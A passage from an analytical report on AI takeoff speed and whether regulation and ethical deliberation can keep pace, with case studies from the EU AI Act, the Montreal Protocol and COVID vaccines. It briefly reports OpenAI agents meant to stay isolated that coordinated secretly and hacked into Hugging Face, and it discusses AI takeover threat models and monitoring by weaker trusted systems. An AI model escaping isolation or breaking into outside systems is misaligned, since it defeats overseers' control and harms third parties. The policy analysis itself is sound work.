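They have also said they would not expect self-improving AI to be an exception. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework "correct and useful unless/until there's a discontinuity". In November Kapoor said he was not surprised that models had done poorly on METR's open-ended tasks.

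The condition makes the normal-technology view easier to test only if the word has a clear meaning. An intelligence explosion might contain no strict discontinuity, so a defender of the view could wait for a jump that never came while AI progress became far too fast for institutions to follow.

Slow diffusion delays gains that depend on millions of people changing how they work, but it does not limit what an AI system can do from inside the company that built it. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

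Ajeya Cotra measures the disagreement by how fast people expect physical technology to advance once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. She suspects that many people who aren't very worried expect such AI soon but think it will transform the physical world only slowly. A country six months ahead in AI would gain little if physical technology kept advancing at its usual speed, but it could impose its will on everybody else if those six months brought centuries' worth of weapons development.

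The table sets out what each view implies for things that people could measure.

| Measure | Normal technology | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended research by AI alone | Improves, but people stay essential | Matches the best researchers soon |
| Pace of AI progress | Slows when spending and computing power stop growing quickly | Keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips |
| Working time saved | Rises over many years as firms reorganise | May still be small when AI research takes off |
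| Physical technology | Advances at about the usual pace, or modestly faster | Barely changes at first, then gains decades or centuries within a year or less |

Slow adoption and ordinary progress in batteries or robots are weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because both views allow for them at this stage. They count more against the gradual version of takeoff, in which AI must automate factories and chip production before the feedback loop is complete. On that view, physical signs should appear before AI can do all of science.

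The first two rows of the table are more useful now, and the evidence for them is mixed. METR's open-ended tasks and Epoch's experiment favour the normal-technology view, at least for the models they tested. The speed-up at Anthropic favours a fast takeoff if AI caused it, but OpenAI's smaller figure and the growth in spending are reasons for doubt. Repeating Epoch's experiment with each new generation of models, on methods those models have not seen, would show whether the ability to invent is catching up. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a single disappointing or impressive release would not show this.

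Researchers also need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research to find out whether AI progress can sustain itself. Most of that information is private. Cotra, who now works at METR, told critics of its Anthropic report that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones. Her own measure would eventually settle the argument, but in a fast takeoff it would barely change until AI had already taken over the research. A government that waited for it to change would have little time to respond.

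## How long do regulation and ethical deliberation take?

Even a government that acts on the first good evidence has to go through five stages. Officials have to notice the problem, enough people have to agree that it is one, somebody has to draft a response, and a parliament or a group of states has to adopt it. Then somebody has to build the capacity to enforce it by hiring inspectors, writing technical standards and punishing the first offender.

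Suppose a regulatory response takes ten years: five to notice the problem and agree on it, one to draft rules, two to adopt them and two to enforce them. Drafting and adopting the rules twice as fast would save only a year and a half, while a disaster that brought immediate agreement might save most of the first five years.

### The pacing problem

Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) quotes the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who in 2011 described the pacing problem as "the growing gap between the pace of science and technology" and the slower response of law and ethics. He blamed laws that assume technology stands still, and legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower. Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while society, the economy and the law change in small steps. If Downes is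 right, the gap must keep growing, whereas in Marchant's account faster institutions could narrow it.

Critics object that both versions treat technology as an outside force that acts on society. Companies design products for particular customers, under existing laws, and people decide whether to use them. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that society's ability to adapt is the main limit on how fast it adopts new technologies. If so, technology can't get far ahead of society. The slow electrification of factories is consistent with this view. But the objection applies only to effects that depend on wide adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody outside OpenAI had adopted them.

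A parliament can also delay deliberately. Laws are hard to repeal, so a parliament that waits a year may learn enough to avoid passing a bad one. Waiting loses its value if the technology has effects in that year that nobody can undo.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that regulation often lags and then catches up. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. The article points out that this counts as success only if the environment doesn't suddenly collapse in the meantime. Societies have done best with risks that work in familiar ways, such as known pollutants, and with systems run by a few expert organisations, such as airlines and nuclear power stations. They have struggled with new kinds of harm, with harm that depends on how people react, and with broad, loosely defined capabilities. AI seems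 to present all three difficulties, although only a small number of companies train the largest models.

### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 14 months after a discussion paper on the subject. The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, with strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants. Governments and the European Parliament were still amending the text when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later.

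| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine the makers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

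The EU postponed the high-risk rules because preparations for applying them were incomplete. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 for technical standards that companies could follow. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

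National governments were late too. Each had until August 2025 to name an authority to supervise the law. Six countries, including Austria and Belgium, still had none in November 2026, and ten more had made only provisional choices, according to the Greek newspaper report *Ευρώπη* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026). The European unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when its new powers began in August 2026 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It can demand documents and access to models, and companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

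The law that postponed these duties took much less time than the Act itself. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The law also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as the ninth prohibition. A ban needs far less technical preparation than a duty to build a safe system, and this one began to apply in December 2026.

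The sixteen-month delay for hiring and credit software may permanently exempt products released in the meantime. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay for a different reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU postponed these demands without fixing them.

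If the current dates hold, the Act will have taken more than seven years from proposal to full effect, not counting the years before 2021 spent recognizing the problem and reaching agreement. The EU's national leaders did not hold their first in-depth discussion of AI until November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

### The ozone treaty

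In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators around the world, could damage the ozone layer. This layer shields living things from radiation that causes skin cancer. CFCs last for decades, long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine. One chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1974 this was still a hypothesis, and nobody had measured any ozone loss.

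The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. Treaty negotiations were slow, and in March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, a drop that no model had predicted.

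After more than a decade of argument, formal talks on binding limits on CFCs opened in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later, in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and it came into force in January 1989. When governments signed, aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would firmly establish that chlorine caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

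A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986 and thought it could have substitutes within about five years. The treaty's design also helped, because members could tighten the limits on listed chemicals without sending a new treaty to every parliament. By 1992 they had replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. A fund paid poorer countries to switch.

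Damage to the ozone layer built up over decades, so governments had time to adopt a weak treaty and strengthen it twice, and that was enough. NASA scientists later simulated a world without the treaty and found that two thirds of global ozone would have been gone by 2065. Recovery is just as slow, and the Antarctic hole should close in about the 2060s.

### A vaccine in eleven months

A Chinese team's genetic sequence of the new coronavirus became public on 10 January 2020. The American company Moderna and government scientists settled on a vaccine design within days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 327 days after the sequence appeared. The fastest previous vaccine, against mumps, took about four years.

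Much of the work behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 was done before the virus appeared. Earlier coronavirus outbreaks, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, had led researchers to study the spike protein that these viruses use to enter cells. By 2017 they knew how to hold the spike in the shape that best trains the immune system. Delivery by messenger RNA relied on a 2005 discovery about how to keep the body from reacting against the RNA. In 2020 the developers could therefore put the new virus's sequence into a mostly existing design.

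Governments also paid companies to overlap steps that they would normally do one after another. Factories made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators read trial data as it came in. The trials were full-sized, with about 44,000 people in Pfizer's. The virus was spreading so widely that enough participants caught it to show within months whether the vaccines worked.

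Authorisation was only the fourth stage. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The vaccine came far too late to prevent the pandemic, which the World Health Organization had declared in March 2020, but researchers at Imperial College London estimated that it prevented about 20 million deaths in its first year of use.

### What made the fast responses fast

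In the fast cases, other people had already finished some of the stages. The vaccine makers could draw on fifteen years of research, and their regulators knew how to judge a trial. The ozone negotiators had the Vienna convention to build on. Governments moved even faster after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. That September they adopted a treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents whose radiation might cross borders, and it came into force in October. The diplomats could work from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

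In all three cases, people noticed the problem and agreed to act after a visible disaster. It is risky to rely on this, since the first disaster may be the one the response was supposed to prevent. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research shows that experts can agree without a disaster, but those experts were few and had little to lose.

The fast responses also had narrow requirements. A government gives up far less by reporting an accident than by letting foreigners inspect its reactors, and replacing one family of chemicals is less disruptive than giving up refrigerators. The AI Act, by contrast, is meant to cover everything from toys to the most advanced models, and much of that range needs separate standards and inspectors.

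### Two responses from 2026

In a speech in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

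The UN's record suggests that a year is very short. Its members promised a global dialogue on AI and a scientific panel in September 2024, and the dialogue first met in July 2026, for two days. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that on the opening day the panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's capabilities. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to carry the idea through.

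Part of what Guterres wants might still be possible by November 2027. He wants countries to share information about serious AI incidents and near misses, which is close to what governments agreed to within five months of Chernobyl. Independent testing of powerful models is much harder because it raises an old problem with inspections, that inspectors can learn a rival's secrets.

A small institution can move faster. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Between one year's conference and the next, the committee changed its rules to limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. It could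 identify the problem and adopt new rules without asking anybody else, and it could enforce them by refusing papers.

Although the committee acted quickly, submissions roughly doubled. The public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. The videos may help reviewers tell who understands their own paper, but they don't give reviewers the extra time that twice as many papers require. The committee called the rules experimental, so it can change them again next year.

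### Judging a revolution before its effects are known

Ethical deliberation is harder to time than lawmaking because it has no clear end. Bostrom doubted early verdicts partly because a technological revolution can change the values by which people judge it. Attitudes to IVF changed in this way. In a 1969 poll, most Americans thought producing babies outside the body was against God's will. In 1978, soon after Louise Brown's birth, 60 per cent approved of IVF.

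*Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a short version of Bostrom's argument, proposes asking how today's moral principles and methods of assessing impact would have performed in earlier revolutions. An ethics panel in Gutenberg's time might have foreseen cheaper Bibles, but hardly the Reformation, modern science, mass literacy or the printing of *Mein Kampf*. Even if it had, it is difficult to say what it should have recommended. The exercise is meant to make people more modest about prediction. It also suggests putting more effort into institutions that gather information and make decisions well, since these are useful whatever happens.

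Moor (2005), in *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, is less willing to wait, and wants ethicists to work alongside engineers from early on and keep revising their judgements. He divides a technological revolution into three stages. In the introduction stage, a few people use the technology as an expensive curiosity. In the permeation stage, the price falls and devices become standard. In the power stage, nearly everyone uses the technology or feels its effects. Ethical problems multiply along the way because each new group of users finds new things to do with it.

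On Moor's account, a gradual technology raises questions a few at a time. An explosive one could go from the first stage to the third within a year or two, so most of the questions would come up at once, when few people had any experience with the technology.

Horner doubts that forecasting can fill the gap, partly because a prediction can change the behaviour it predicts and sudden breaks can make past experience useless. Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, offers a partial answer by separating two kinds of question. Some arise from the technology itself, however people use it. For example, engineers knew before the first nuclear power station opened that it would leave radioactive waste. Others depend on products and habits that do not exist yet, so the answers are only as good as the forecasts behind them. Brey still favours forecasting, since considering only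 the first kind of question would miss most of the problems. Horner's doubts seem a good reason to begin with the first kind.

### The long reflection

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed a far longer deliberation. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord imagines humanity first reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe to a low level and keeping it there. People would then spend what he calls the "long reflection" working out what sort of future would be best before creating it. Ord suggests this could take centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned a million years. Ordinary life and politics would continue in the meantime, and people would postpone only irreversible choices, such as remaking human nature or dividing up other star systems.

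The case for such patience is partly arithmetic. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, and each year is worth about the same, a thousand-year delay gives up one millionth of the total value. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything through a permanent mistake by more than one in a million. This calculation assumes that people alive now have no special claim and that the wait itself is safe.

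Hanson disputes the second assumption, arguing that to stop every government, company or group of settlers from going ahead, somebody would need to hold the powers of a world government for centuries. Such a government might never give up those powers, or might leave civilisation stagnant. MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he says people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in everything else. People might also never agree, just as philosophers still disagree about the good life after well over two thousand years of argument.

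The long reflection starts only after the dangers are under control, so in an explosive arrival it would not help with decisions that people have to make during the dangerous months. Its more modest principle, that nobody should take an irreversible step while the question behind that step is unresolved, is useful immediately and does not require a world government.

### Which questions can wait?

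People need to settle a question about a technology before it arrives if they could not undo a wrong answer. Guterres told the Security Council in November that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A rule on that would come too late if it were adopted after a mistaken launch. Whether to make a mirror bacterium is the same kind of question. People also need to settle beforehand who will have the authority to decide, which the norm against gene-edited babies did not specify.

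Some regulatory questions can wait, such as who pays when a chatbot gives bad financial advice or how best to label AI-made pictures. A poor first rule does limited harm in such cases, and regulators will improve it with experience. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends laws with planned reviews as the normal way to regulate new technologies, but treats extreme risks separately because planners should try to imagine them before they happen.

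Other questions are urgent, but nobody can answer them in time. Philosophers and scientists are unlikely to settle soon whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. A parliament can still postpone steps that would be very hard to reverse, such as giving AI systems the vote, until more is known. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research similarly gave scientists and their opponents a rule they could accept while they continued to disagree.

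The table compares the cases so far. The end date of each window depends on what people were trying to achieve, and several windows could reasonably be given a different one. For the AI laws and the UN framework, the count starts from the formal proposal or call, which came well after the first warnings.

| Response | Counted from | What it had to come before | Window | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
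| International control of the atomic bomb | 1939 | A second nuclear power, 1949 | 10 years | Never achieved |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1939 | Dozens of nuclear-armed states | Still open | 31 years |
| Sweden's data law | c. 1966 | Mass-market home computers, 1977 | About 11 years | About 7 years |
| British embryo law | 1969 | First IVF birth, 1978 | 9 years | 22 years |
| Recombinant DNA pause and guidelines | 1971 | A serious accident, which never came | Unknown | 3 to 5 years |
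| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | Severe ozone loss worldwide, mid-21st century | Several decades | 15 years |
| Nuclear accident reporting | 1986 | The next major accident, 2011 | 25 years | 6 months |
| Chinese criminal law on gene-edited babies | 2015 | First births, 2018 | 3 years | 6 years |
| COVID-19 vaccine | January 2020 | A pandemic, March 2020 | 2 months | 11 months to authorisation |
| EU powers over advanced AI models | April 2021 | AI that can replace AI researchers, perhaps 2027 | Perhaps 6 years | Over 5 years |
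| EU rules for high-risk AI | April 2021 | No agreed point | Unknown | About 7 years, if not delayed again |
| Rule against mirror life | 2024 | First mirror bacterium, perhaps 2034 or later | 10 years or more | 2 years so far |
| STOC's rules on submissions | 2026 | The next round of papers | Under a year | Under a year |
| UN framework on AI risks | November 2026 | AI that can replace AI researchers, perhaps 2027 | Perhaps a year | At least a year |

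## Does a slower arrival leave society better prepared?

Most of the responses in that table took years, so a slower arrival should give more of them a chance to be ready in time. But a slow arrival also gives a technology time to gain defenders, and it may never alarm anyone. In the debate about AI, a "slow" takeoff doesn't always mean more years to prepare.

### The case for a slow takeoff

In a 2014 working paper, Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which speed of takeoff would be better for people. They defined takeoff as the transition from the first AI with roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds people in almost every area. They called it fast if it took months, weeks or days, and slow if it took years or decades.

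They preferred a slow takeoff, mainly because more safety research would get done. In 2014 nobody knew what form advanced AI would take, so early safety work might address the wrong kind of system. During a slow takeoff, researchers would understand the threat much better, which could make their work several times more valuable. Many more people would also see the danger as imminent, and the total amount of work might grow hundreds of times. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so a hundred researchers can't always do in one year what one could do in a hundred years, but a slower takeoff also leaves more time for work that has to be done in sequence.

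Growth in public concern is less certain. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it could match or exceed support for work on climate change, but climate change is not an encouraging precedent. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and confirmed its likely importance two or three decades before it reached the political agenda.

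A slow takeoff would also let more developers keep up. The company with the first such system would probably license copies, and rivals would have time to build their own. Power would then be distributed more as it is now, and less would depend on one system behaving well. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it unclear whether this would be better overall. Chan and colleagues see a danger in power becoming more concentrated, because states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A state whose AI improved fast enough could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

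People could also learn from weaker systems and use them to restrain stronger ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the most workable ways to prevent an AI takeover rely on weaker, trusted AI systems, for example to monitor stronger ones or to secure important computers against attack. This works best if each new system is only a little more capable than the one watching it. In this respect, many small steps in quick succession might be safer than one large step after a long wait.

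### Attack and defence do not speed up equally

AI will speed up some activities more than others, and defenders often depend on the ones it speeds up less. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but only vaccines have to be manufactured, transported and administered.

Suppose a virus and its vaccine each take ten months to design, and the vaccine takes another ten to make and deliver. If AI cuts each design time to one month, defenders need 11 months instead of 20. But while they make and deliver the vaccine, an attacker can design ten more viruses instead of one.

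Designing the COVID-19 vaccines took so little time that even instant design would have saved hardly any of the nearly 11 months before the first authorisation.

Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in computer security, but Chan and colleagues note that human procedures could slow defenders even there. A hospital may need to test a security patch before installing it, while an attacker can act without anyone's approval.

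The order of advances also affects the danger. An AI model that can help people make pathogens does more harm if it arrives before developers know how to prevent its misuse. If AI surpassed people in only a few fields at first, society would have more time to respond.

A slower arrival helps with much of this. A vaccine factory takes just as long to build, but fewer new threats appear while people are building it.

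### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known reason to doubt that more time helps is the Collingridge dilemma, that by the time people know a technology's harms, they may no longer be able to control it. In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) argued that entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale all made mature technologies harder to alter.

A slower arrival delays both the point when a technology's harms become clear and the point when its defenders become too strong to overrule, so whether it helps depends on which comes first. Suppose the harms become clear in year 4, the defenders become too strong in year 6, and a law takes three years to pass. The law passes in year 7, a year too late. If the technology develops half as fast, the harms become clear in year 8 and the law passes in year 11, a year before the defenders become too strong.

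Now suppose the defenders become too strong in year 4 and the harms become clear only in year 6. At half the speed, those dates become years 8 and 12, so lawmakers learn of the harms four years too late instead of two. Section 230, the American law that protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts, resembles this case. Some of the companies it protected had very large numbers of users before the law's harms became clear.

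Even learning about a risk in time may not be enough to prepare society for it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an argument about fisheries by the ecologist Donald Ludwig and his colleagues. When nobody is sure how many fish a fleet can safely catch, the people who profit from fishing press for a high estimate, and the fleet ends up catching too many. A technology that arrives slowly gives the people who profit from it more years, and often more money, to press for optimistic estimates of its risks.

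But the dilemma doesn't always hold. Collingridge thought nuclear power was its strongest example, yet civil nuclear power has turned out much safer than people expected in the 1970s. One estimate is that radiation from Chernobyl will eventually cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, although estimates vary widely. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Hardly anyone opposed strict safety at nuclear plants, so engineers could add many layers of protection without knowing which failure to expect.

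Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that people can reverse or correct later, rather than rely on better predictions. This approach works much better for software that screens job applicants, which an employer can switch off, than for an AI model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

### More years of exposure

Some risks accumulate with time. If the chance of a catastrophe such as a great-power war is 1 per cent a year before very advanced AI arrives, the total risk is about 3 per cent over three years and about 14 per cent over fifteen. Forethought suspects these years could be unusually dangerous. AI might help people engineer pandemics before the best defences exist, and rival powers might be especially likely to fight before one of them gains a decisive lead.

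This calculation assumes that each year is equally dangerous however long the period lasts. If a slower arrival cut the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, fifteen years would carry about the same total risk as three years at the higher rate. Extra time alone wouldn't lower the annual risk, so people would probably have to use it to build defences.

A longer transition also lets more companies, governments and criminals acquire dangerous capabilities. Having several developers protects against one seizing control, but for some dangers, such as an engineered virus, safety depends on the least careful of them. Forethought expects, with low confidence, that wider use of AI before the critical period would do more good than harm, partly because governments could make better decisions with it.

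### Change that raises no alarm

People could lose control of their societies even if AI improves gradually and no AI system plots against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

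If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens. Competition would speed up the change, because a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't.

People might not notice, because much of the change would look like success. The economy could grow rapidly, crime could fall and elections could continue, while AI systems made more and more of the real decisions. The obvious remedies might also backfire. If the government shared out the wealth that AI produced, citizens would depend on it for their income, but it would no longer need their taxes.

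Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out effective resistance. It includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, but he argues that people who feel threatened organise and fight back. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause abrupt social conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. He calls this a "social singularity". If he is right, a technology that arrives gradually could still cause sudden political change.

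Jedlička's argument makes it hard to believe that people would drift into powerlessness without a struggle, but it doesn't show that they would win. Kulveit and colleagues worry that strikes, boycotts and protests would lose their force once AI could replace the strikers and help the police predict the protests. Their argument implies that the absence of a shock is poor evidence of safety. It doesn't imply that a fast arrival would be safer, since that could remove people's bargaining power just as thoroughly and sooner. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which could reveal this loss of power even while economic growth looked healthy.

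### Why a "slow" takeoff may leave fewer years

Paul Christiano used "slow takeoff" mainly to mean smooth progress. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already useful enough to change the economy and speed up research. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a programming assistant that does 1 per cent of the work of creating a new AI system, and more advanced systems that do 2, 5 or 50 per cent.

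That early help makes very advanced AI arrive sooner. Suppose it is ten units of research away, and people working alone complete one unit a year. With smooth progress, AI doubles the pace after four units and again after eight, so the research takes six and a half years. With a late jump, AI contributes nothing until people have completed nine units, then finishes the last one in about a month, so the research takes just over nine years.

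| | Smooth progress | Late jump |
|---|---|---|
| Years before AI speeds up research | 4 | 9 |
| Years from then until very advanced AI | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 6.5 | 9.1 |

A society that starts preparing immediately has more time to prepare if progress comes in a late jump than if it is smooth. One that waits until AI is visibly speeding up research has two and a half years if progress is smooth, but only about a month if there is a jump. Smooth progress is therefore better mainly if most people won't act until they see the effects.

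The comparison assumes that both routes need the same amount of research. But a jump might come from an unexpected idea that made much of the remaining research unnecessary, so it could arrive sooner than smooth progress would have. Critics of Christiano's argument also point to human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains similar in many ways to ours, but far less than a tenth of our technology. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, whereas companies try to make every AI system as useful as they can. AI already does a large share of the research work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which fits his picture better than one in which AI helps only at the end.

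*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp". The main risk it describes is that policymakers will hear "slow" and assume they have more years.

### Would starting soon make takeoff slower?

In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that advanced AI arrives soon but then improves slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the strongest case its two authors could make for this view, though neither fully accepted it.

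They agree that a late start followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but argue that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. If the world keeps adding chips while AI software stands still, a later breakthrough can use all of them at once, a situation known as a compute overhang. Waiting might also make cooperation harder. When the post appeared, a few Western companies led the field and most openly supported safety work, but later there might be more companies, in more countries, with less interest in safety.

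The case also depends on time being more valuable during takeoff than before it. During takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and lawmakers would have something concrete to regulate. One reader guessed that a pause would add six months now but remove about three months during takeoff. If so, avoiding the pause is better only if a month of takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another reader thought that, for AI safety research, a month of takeoff was worth ten months now. Nobody has measured the ratio, so the argument could go either way.

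A third reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can bring the start forward but has much less control over what follows. Extra investment could even make takeoff faster. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, the largest overhang is in software efficiency, and spending more before investment reaches its maximum makes an explosive takeoff significantly faster. Using up the spare chips early might therefore do little good.

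Hurrying also encourages rivals to hurry, which makes the hoped-for cooperation less likely. And in 2024 Altman sought investors for a vast expansion of chip-making, which could add to the overhang he had warned about.

### Which dates repay the most effort?

Forethought's note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The comparison is of "leverage", Forethought's term for how much good a given effort would do if a date turned out to be right, regardless of how likely that date is.

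Some people argue for concentrating on the earliest date, since fewer people are preparing for it and the risk of an AI takeover would be higher. Forethought replies that preventing a takeover achieves more if the future that follows is a good one. Two of its researchers therefore estimated four probabilities for each date, assuming no AI takeover:

- that no group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all the world's resources;
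- that no other global catastrophe ruins the future;
- that enough of the people with power have good values;
- that they then avoid serious mistakes in developing those values and reconciling them with other people's.

Multiplying the four gives a rough value for the future, where 1 is close to the best possible.

| AI research automated by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
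| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The first researcher's published probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but 2035 still has the highest value. The value for 2035 is 29 per cent higher than for 2027 in one set of estimates and 54 per cent higher in the other. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

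Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would manage this. It thinks donors should look closer to 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. It tentatively favours 2045 for people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover.

This ranking is fragile. The first researcher calls several of the numbers "illegible guesses", and Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The low values for 2045 depend heavily on the assumptions that China is more likely to lead in AI by then and that extreme concentration of power is much more likely under Chinese leadership. The second researcher puts that risk at 50 per cent if China leads and 10 to 20 per cent if the United States does.

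Forethought also expects later takeoffs to be slower, partly because if AI is hard to improve, progress will come later and be slower. This claim and Altman's could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Forethought is inferring what the world would probably be like if AI research were still not fully automated decades from now. Altman was predicting the effect of deliberately waiting, which would not make AI any harder to improve.

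### When extra time helps

Extra time improves a response if somebody has noticed the problem, can do something about it and has a reason to. All three conditions held for ozone depletion by 1987. Scientists had measured it, substitutes for the chemicals causing it were within reach, and every country stood to lose if it continued.

A slower arrival helps society prepare much less if people don't notice it has begun. Chan and colleagues warn that AI companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. A slower takeoff inside a company would then help its staff prepare, but not a government that didn't know about it.

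The lack of a shared reason to act can be just as damaging. The governments negotiating over the Baruch Plan had time to reach an agreement on atomic weapons but wanted incompatible terms. Forethought expects a slower takeoff to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. It expects the largest benefit for catastrophes such as pandemics, followed by concentration of power, damage to a society's ability to find out what is true, and the corruption of human values. Extra years can be as useful to people hoping to seize power as to anyone else.

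Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should try to make takeoff slower but focus their safety research on a fast one. Safety work done beforehand may be most of the work available in a fast takeoff, whereas other researchers will do a great deal of it later if takeoff is slow.

Making a fast takeoff less likely can conflict with making one safer. An AI modelled closely on the brain would probably be harder to understand and control, which would make it a bad design to have in a fast takeoff. But a system that is hard to understand might also be less able to improve itself quickly, so choosing that design could make a fast takeoff less likely.

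## What can be done before a sudden arrival, and can the arrival be slowed?

If a response would come too late, a society can do more of the work beforehand so that the response takes less time. It can also slow the technology to allow more time to prepare, or build defences that help against many threats and so need less warning of any particular one.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

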